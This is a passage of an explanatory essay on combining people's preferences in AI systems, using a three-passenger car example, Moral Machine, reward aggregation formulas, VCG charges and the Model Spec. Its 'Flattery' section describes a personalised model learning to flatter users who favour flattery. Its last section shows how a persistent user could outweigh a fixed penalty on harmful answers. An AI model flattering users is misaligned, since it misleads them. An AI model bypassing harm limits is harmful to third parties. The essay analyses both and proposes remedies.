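But the theorem applies to the averaged model, not to the individual passengers. The average of the three passengers' vectors is (0.67, 1.67), which scores the fast style 2 and the smooth style 5. A Thurstone–Mosteller model with this vector predicts that 99.9% of people prefer the smooth style, although two of the three passengers prefer the fast one. Every voting rule then picks the smooth style. The rules agree because averaging replaces a real disagreement with small random variation around one typical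 voter, so the researchers in effect chose a rule when they decided to average the vectors.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theorem to other definitions of a better option, including one based on majority preference, and finds the same winner.

On the Moral Machine data, averaging seems to have changed few decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the average vector's choice with the Borda winner of rankings sampled from the individual models. The two choices matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures don't show whether the remaining 2–5% usually went against the same people.

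The test also took the individual models as given, though they may be inaccurate. In a simulation with ten features, models fitted to 30 choices per person led to the right group decision 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4%. Moral Machine had only about 14 choices per person and more than twice as many features as the simulation. The researchers point to later work that assumes individual vectors come from a common distribution, which lets everyone's data improve each person's model.

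They also expect much of the noise from careless or badly informed answers to cancel out. Averaging cancels out random slips but not a misunderstanding that most visitors share. They acknowledge that the features are contentious. A vector can give weight to any feature in the list, including gender and profession, and it is far from obvious that either should affect whether a person lives. The list also omits things that should matter, such as how likely each person is to die.

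### Decisive answers and strong feelings

Ruth's weight is five times as large as Omar's or Lucy's, but training can only estimate how much someone values each option multiplied by how consistently they choose. Ruth may value smoothness more than the others value speed, perhaps because she gets badly carsick, or she may value it exactly as much and choose five times as consistently. In the second case, her true scores would be 0, 3 and 1.4, and the sums would be 6 for the fast style, 3 for the smooth one and 4.2 for the compromise. The fast style would then win instead of the smooth one, even though nobody's choices had changed.

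A sum of Bradley–Terry rewards therefore gives more weight to people who answer consistently. In life-and-death dilemmas, someone who always saves the younger person without much thought gets a longer vector, and so more influence, than someone who agonises and answers differently on different days.

Noothigattu and colleagues raise a similar objection to Freedman and colleagues' kidney allocation system, which used choice probabilities as measures of social benefit. They note that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much. A version of this objection applies to Noothigattu and colleagues' own averaging, because the length of each vector comes from choice probabilities too.

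Small samples make this worse. With 14 choices and 23 weights, some vector will usually fit all of a person's choices, and its length may then depend mostly on when the fitting stops or how strongly it penalises large weights.

Rescaling everyone's vector to length 1 would make the average for the three passengers (0.67, 0.33), and the fast style would win. This stops decisive people from gaining extra influence, but it also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is unfair to Ruth if she really is carsick.

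People have a reason to exaggerate when asked directly how much they care. Asking what they would give up, such as minutes of waiting, provides a common unit, but a minute matters more to a busy parent than to someone with a free afternoon. Comparing people by minutes assumes that a minute matters equally to everyone. Any comparison of preference strength between people needs a similar assumption, and that assumption can decide the outcome.

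### What averaging does to a minority

Even if everyone's vector has the same length, averaging can give a minority less than its share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a population of two groups, each of which agrees internally. The angle between the groups' vectors determines how often they disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on half of all pairs of options. The table applies their formula to a minority of 30%.

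| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority gets almost its full share when the groups nearly agree. It gets far less when they want nearly opposite things, because the opposing vectors partly cancel out and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

The result is worse if people misreport what they want. Suppose the two groups are at 90 degrees and the minority reports its vector honestly. The majority can report a vector tilted 25 degrees away from the minority's, and the average then points exactly where the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. So in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are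 similar in size and almost directly opposed, there is no stable outcome.

This analysis assumes that people know roughly what everyone else wants and can report any vector they like. One visitor among 1.3 million has little reason to work out a strategy, and could express one only through choices between outcomes. An organised campaign could do so more easily. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* also warns about people who vote more than once. Where vectors can have any length, as in the original method, a simpler way to gain influence is to base every answer on one feature.

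Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first takes the median of each weight separately, so no individual can gain by lying about their preferences. But in a population of two groups, the median is always the majority's vector. The second picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Again, nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% wins 30% of disputes on average. Economists have long objected that random selection leaves too much to chance. It would also never pick the compromise for the three passengers, because that compromise is nobody's first choice.

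### A dial from the worst-off to the best-off

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply similar ideas to language models. They first learn a reward function for each rater, using personal weights on shared features. They then combine the rewards r₁ to r_N with a formula that covers a whole range of rules:

R = (1/α) × ln[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N].

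At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering α moves the result towards the lowest individual reward, and raising α moves it towards the highest.

For the three passengers, α = −1 gives the compromise a score of 1.8, the fast style 1.0 and the smooth style 0.4. The choice switches from the compromise to the smooth style at about α = −0.1 and stays there for all higher values. No value of α picks the fast style, because the formula depends on the amounts of reward, not on how many passengers prefer each style.

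Park and colleagues justify the formula with six principles from social choice theory. One is that raising somebody's reward should raise the total, and another is that it should not matter which person has which reward. A third, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from better-off people to worse-off ones. In its usual form, this principle rules out positive values of α, which favour the best-off. The six principles still allow every negative value, so for the three passengers they allow both the smooth style and the compromise.

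The experiments provide little evidence about combining different people's preferences. Park and colleagues learned personal rewards for the five most active workers in a dataset of Reddit summary comparisons, using 5,373 comparisons from each worker. The best versions predicted choices better than a pooled model. But when the researchers tested the formula, they combined three qualities of a summary (accuracy, coverage and coherence) rather than the preferences of different people.

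### Charging people for their influence

Park and colleagues also consider raters who state their opinions as percentages. Suppose 99 raters give answer A 20% and answer B 80%, and one rater gives A 60% and B 40%. The rule that protects the worst-off takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales them to add up to 100%, giving 33% for A and 67% for B.

A rule that protects the worst-off gives a lot of power to anyone who can pretend to be badly off, so the one dissenter can do better by lying. If this rater reports about 87% for A and 13% for B, the lowest figures are 20% and 13%, which rescale to the 60% and 40% the dissenter wanted. This would work just as well against a million other raters. With a plain average of the 100 reports, the same lie would move A only from 20.4% to 20.7%.

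The proposed remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory that charges people for the harm their report does to others. The charge for rater i is

(the others' total loss with i's report) − (the lowest total loss they could have without it).

Loss here means the distance between a rater's own percentages and the combined ones. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of distance, each rater does best under this charge by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

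In the three-passenger example, the sum rule would pick the fast style without Ruth, giving Omar and Lucy 6 points between them. Ruth's report changes the choice to the smooth style, which is worth nothing to them, so she pays 6. If the smooth style is really worth 15 to her, she is still better off. If it is worth only 4 and she exaggerated, she ends up 2 points worse off than with the fast style. Omar and Lucy pay nothing because neither changes the outcome.

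Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect such charges as taxes, or that a company could deduct them from raters' pay, but they have not tried this with real raters. The proof also assumes that one unit of cost means the same to everybody, but a rich rater could buy influence that a poor one could not afford. It also uses the same measure of distance for everyone, so it cannot account for a rater who cares more about the result. The mechanism gets people to report their percentages honestly, but it does not solve the problem of comparing how strongly they feel.

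### Whose preferences should count

All these rules take the list of people as given. For the kidney system, the judgements came from 289 online workers, not from patients waiting for a transplant. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a later version of their method that helps a Pittsburgh charity distribute donated food. Its voters were well informed, and models of their preferences predicted roughly 90% of their choices. They were donors, volunteers, employees and representatives of the organisations that receive the food, so the people who eat it had a say only through those organisations.

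One position is that the system should follow each user's own preferences. This is most convincing when the choice affects only the user, as with the length of an answer. It doesn't settle cases that affect other people, such as one involving a noisy neighbour.

Another view is that a sample of the population should decide, as with Moral Machine. This gives non-users a chance to take part, but visitors to a website are not a random sample of pedestrians. Kirk, Bean and colleagues surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) and found it unclear how to collect feedback on subjective values without bias. Even a perfect sample would include only a few people from a small minority, and the majority would outvote them under most of the rules above.

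A third position gives priority to those a decision affects, whether or not they provided any data. Young children, future generations and animals cannot fill in comparisons. In Moral Machine, for example, a dog can be among those killed, but only people choose the outcome. Somebody else has to estimate what these individuals want or need, with no held-out choices to check the estimate against. Leaving them out is also an estimate, because it gives them a weight of zero.

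Finally, the company that develops a model can set limits that no user's preferences override. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

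In the new version, OpenAI also removed most of the detailed rules on style so that tone and style could follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A new section covers how models should use memories and past conversations to understand what someone wants. This text serves much the same purpose as a person vector. Personal preferences mainly govern what affects the user, and the company sets the limits that apply to everyone.

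Publishing limits lets outsiders read and criticise them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says one of its aims is for more people to be able to understand AI and help shape it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several principles already settle many of the new examples, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. Those are the cases in which a user's wishes conflict with other people's interests. A model's behaviour may also differ from the written limits, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. More fundamentally, the public did not elect the company, and being able to comment on its rules does not give people a vote on them.

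### The case for personalisation

Where decisions can differ by user, personalisation avoids most of these problems. If Omar, Lucy and Ruth each had their own car, they would get 3, 3 and 15 points, the most that each can get from any of the three styles. Nobody would need to decide whether Ruth's 15 points are comparable with Omar's 3, since the best style for one person does not depend on the scale of that person's scores. Nor would anyone gain by misreporting, because a false answer would only make their own car worse. (People still influence each other slightly if their data help to train the shared features.)

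Personalisation also helps people whom a vote would always leave out. A student who needs information about a grant can get it even if most students find it irrelevant. This works only if the system learns what the person wants from the available data, and with real annotators it often fails to do so.

### Flattery

A person vector can encode the taste for flattery that participants showed in the PRISM-X experiment. Suppose each answer is scored on two features, accuracy and flattery. A careful answer scores (3, 0) and a flattering one (1, 2). A user with weights of (1, 2) scores the careful answer 3 and the flattering one 5, so a personalised system flatters this user. If the average weights in the population are (1, 0.5), a pooled model scores the answers 3 and 2 and gives everyone the careful one.

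Pooling therefore protects the people most susceptible to flattery, but only while the average taste for flattery is low. It also gives people who dislike flattery more of it than they want.

A developer could let users personalise length and tone but fix the weight on flattery at zero for everyone. To do this, the developer has to find flattery among the learned features, which rarely correspond to single qualities. The developer also has to decide that some of people's preferences should not count, which is easier to defend if users say, when asked, that they would rather hear the truth.

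### Like-minded groups

Personalisation could also divide people into groups that never encounter each other's views. Suppose someone picks answers that lean towards one political party 60% of the time and towards its rival the other 40%. A system that always gives the answer with the higher predicted score will lean towards the first party every time, even though the person's preference is mild. If the system then learns from their reactions, it gets no new evidence about how they would respond to answers favouring the rival.

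Methods that describe new users by their similarity to existing ones may add to this effect, because they fill gaps in what a system knows about a person with the views of similar users. A system can reduce the effect by giving each kind of answer as often as the person would choose it, or by presenting both sides of contested questions to everyone.

It is unclear how large this effect would be in practice. PRISM-X measured satisfaction over four rounds of conversation, which cannot show what months of use would do to people's opinions. A single model for everyone has the opposite drawback, because any political slant it has reaches all its users.

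### Users who want to do harm

Personalisation works badly when a user wants to hurt someone. If a user wants help harassing a former partner, an accurate vector for that user makes the system more useful for harassment. The former partner has supplied no data and has no weight in the score.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the scores of harmful answers does not reliably stop a system from choosing them. Suppose option B in the first table were a harmful answer, C a harmless one, and Ruth the user. A penalty of 10 points lowers B from 15 to 5, below C's 7. But if Ruth's vector were twice as long, B would score 30 − 10 = 20 and C would score 14. Since a vector's length reflects consistency, a user could overcome any fixed penalty by asking for the same kind of thing persistently enough.

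A firm limit avoids this by removing harmful answers before the system applies personal scores:

chosen answer = the permitted answer with the highest w_h · φ(x, y).

The vector w_h can only affect the choice among permitted answers, however long it becomes. Similarly, the car in Noothigattu and colleagues' work applies the law first and uses the vote only afterwards. They hope to add ethical principles over time and keep the vote for cases the principles don't settle.

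The limit works only as well as the list of permitted answers. A nurse may ask which dose of a drug is lethal in order to avoid it, and a poisoner may ask in order to use it. Treating them the same way either denies the nurse useful information or endangers the poisoner's victim. A person vector could help the system tell them apart, but a poisoner could make the choices a nurse would make until the system's estimate changed.
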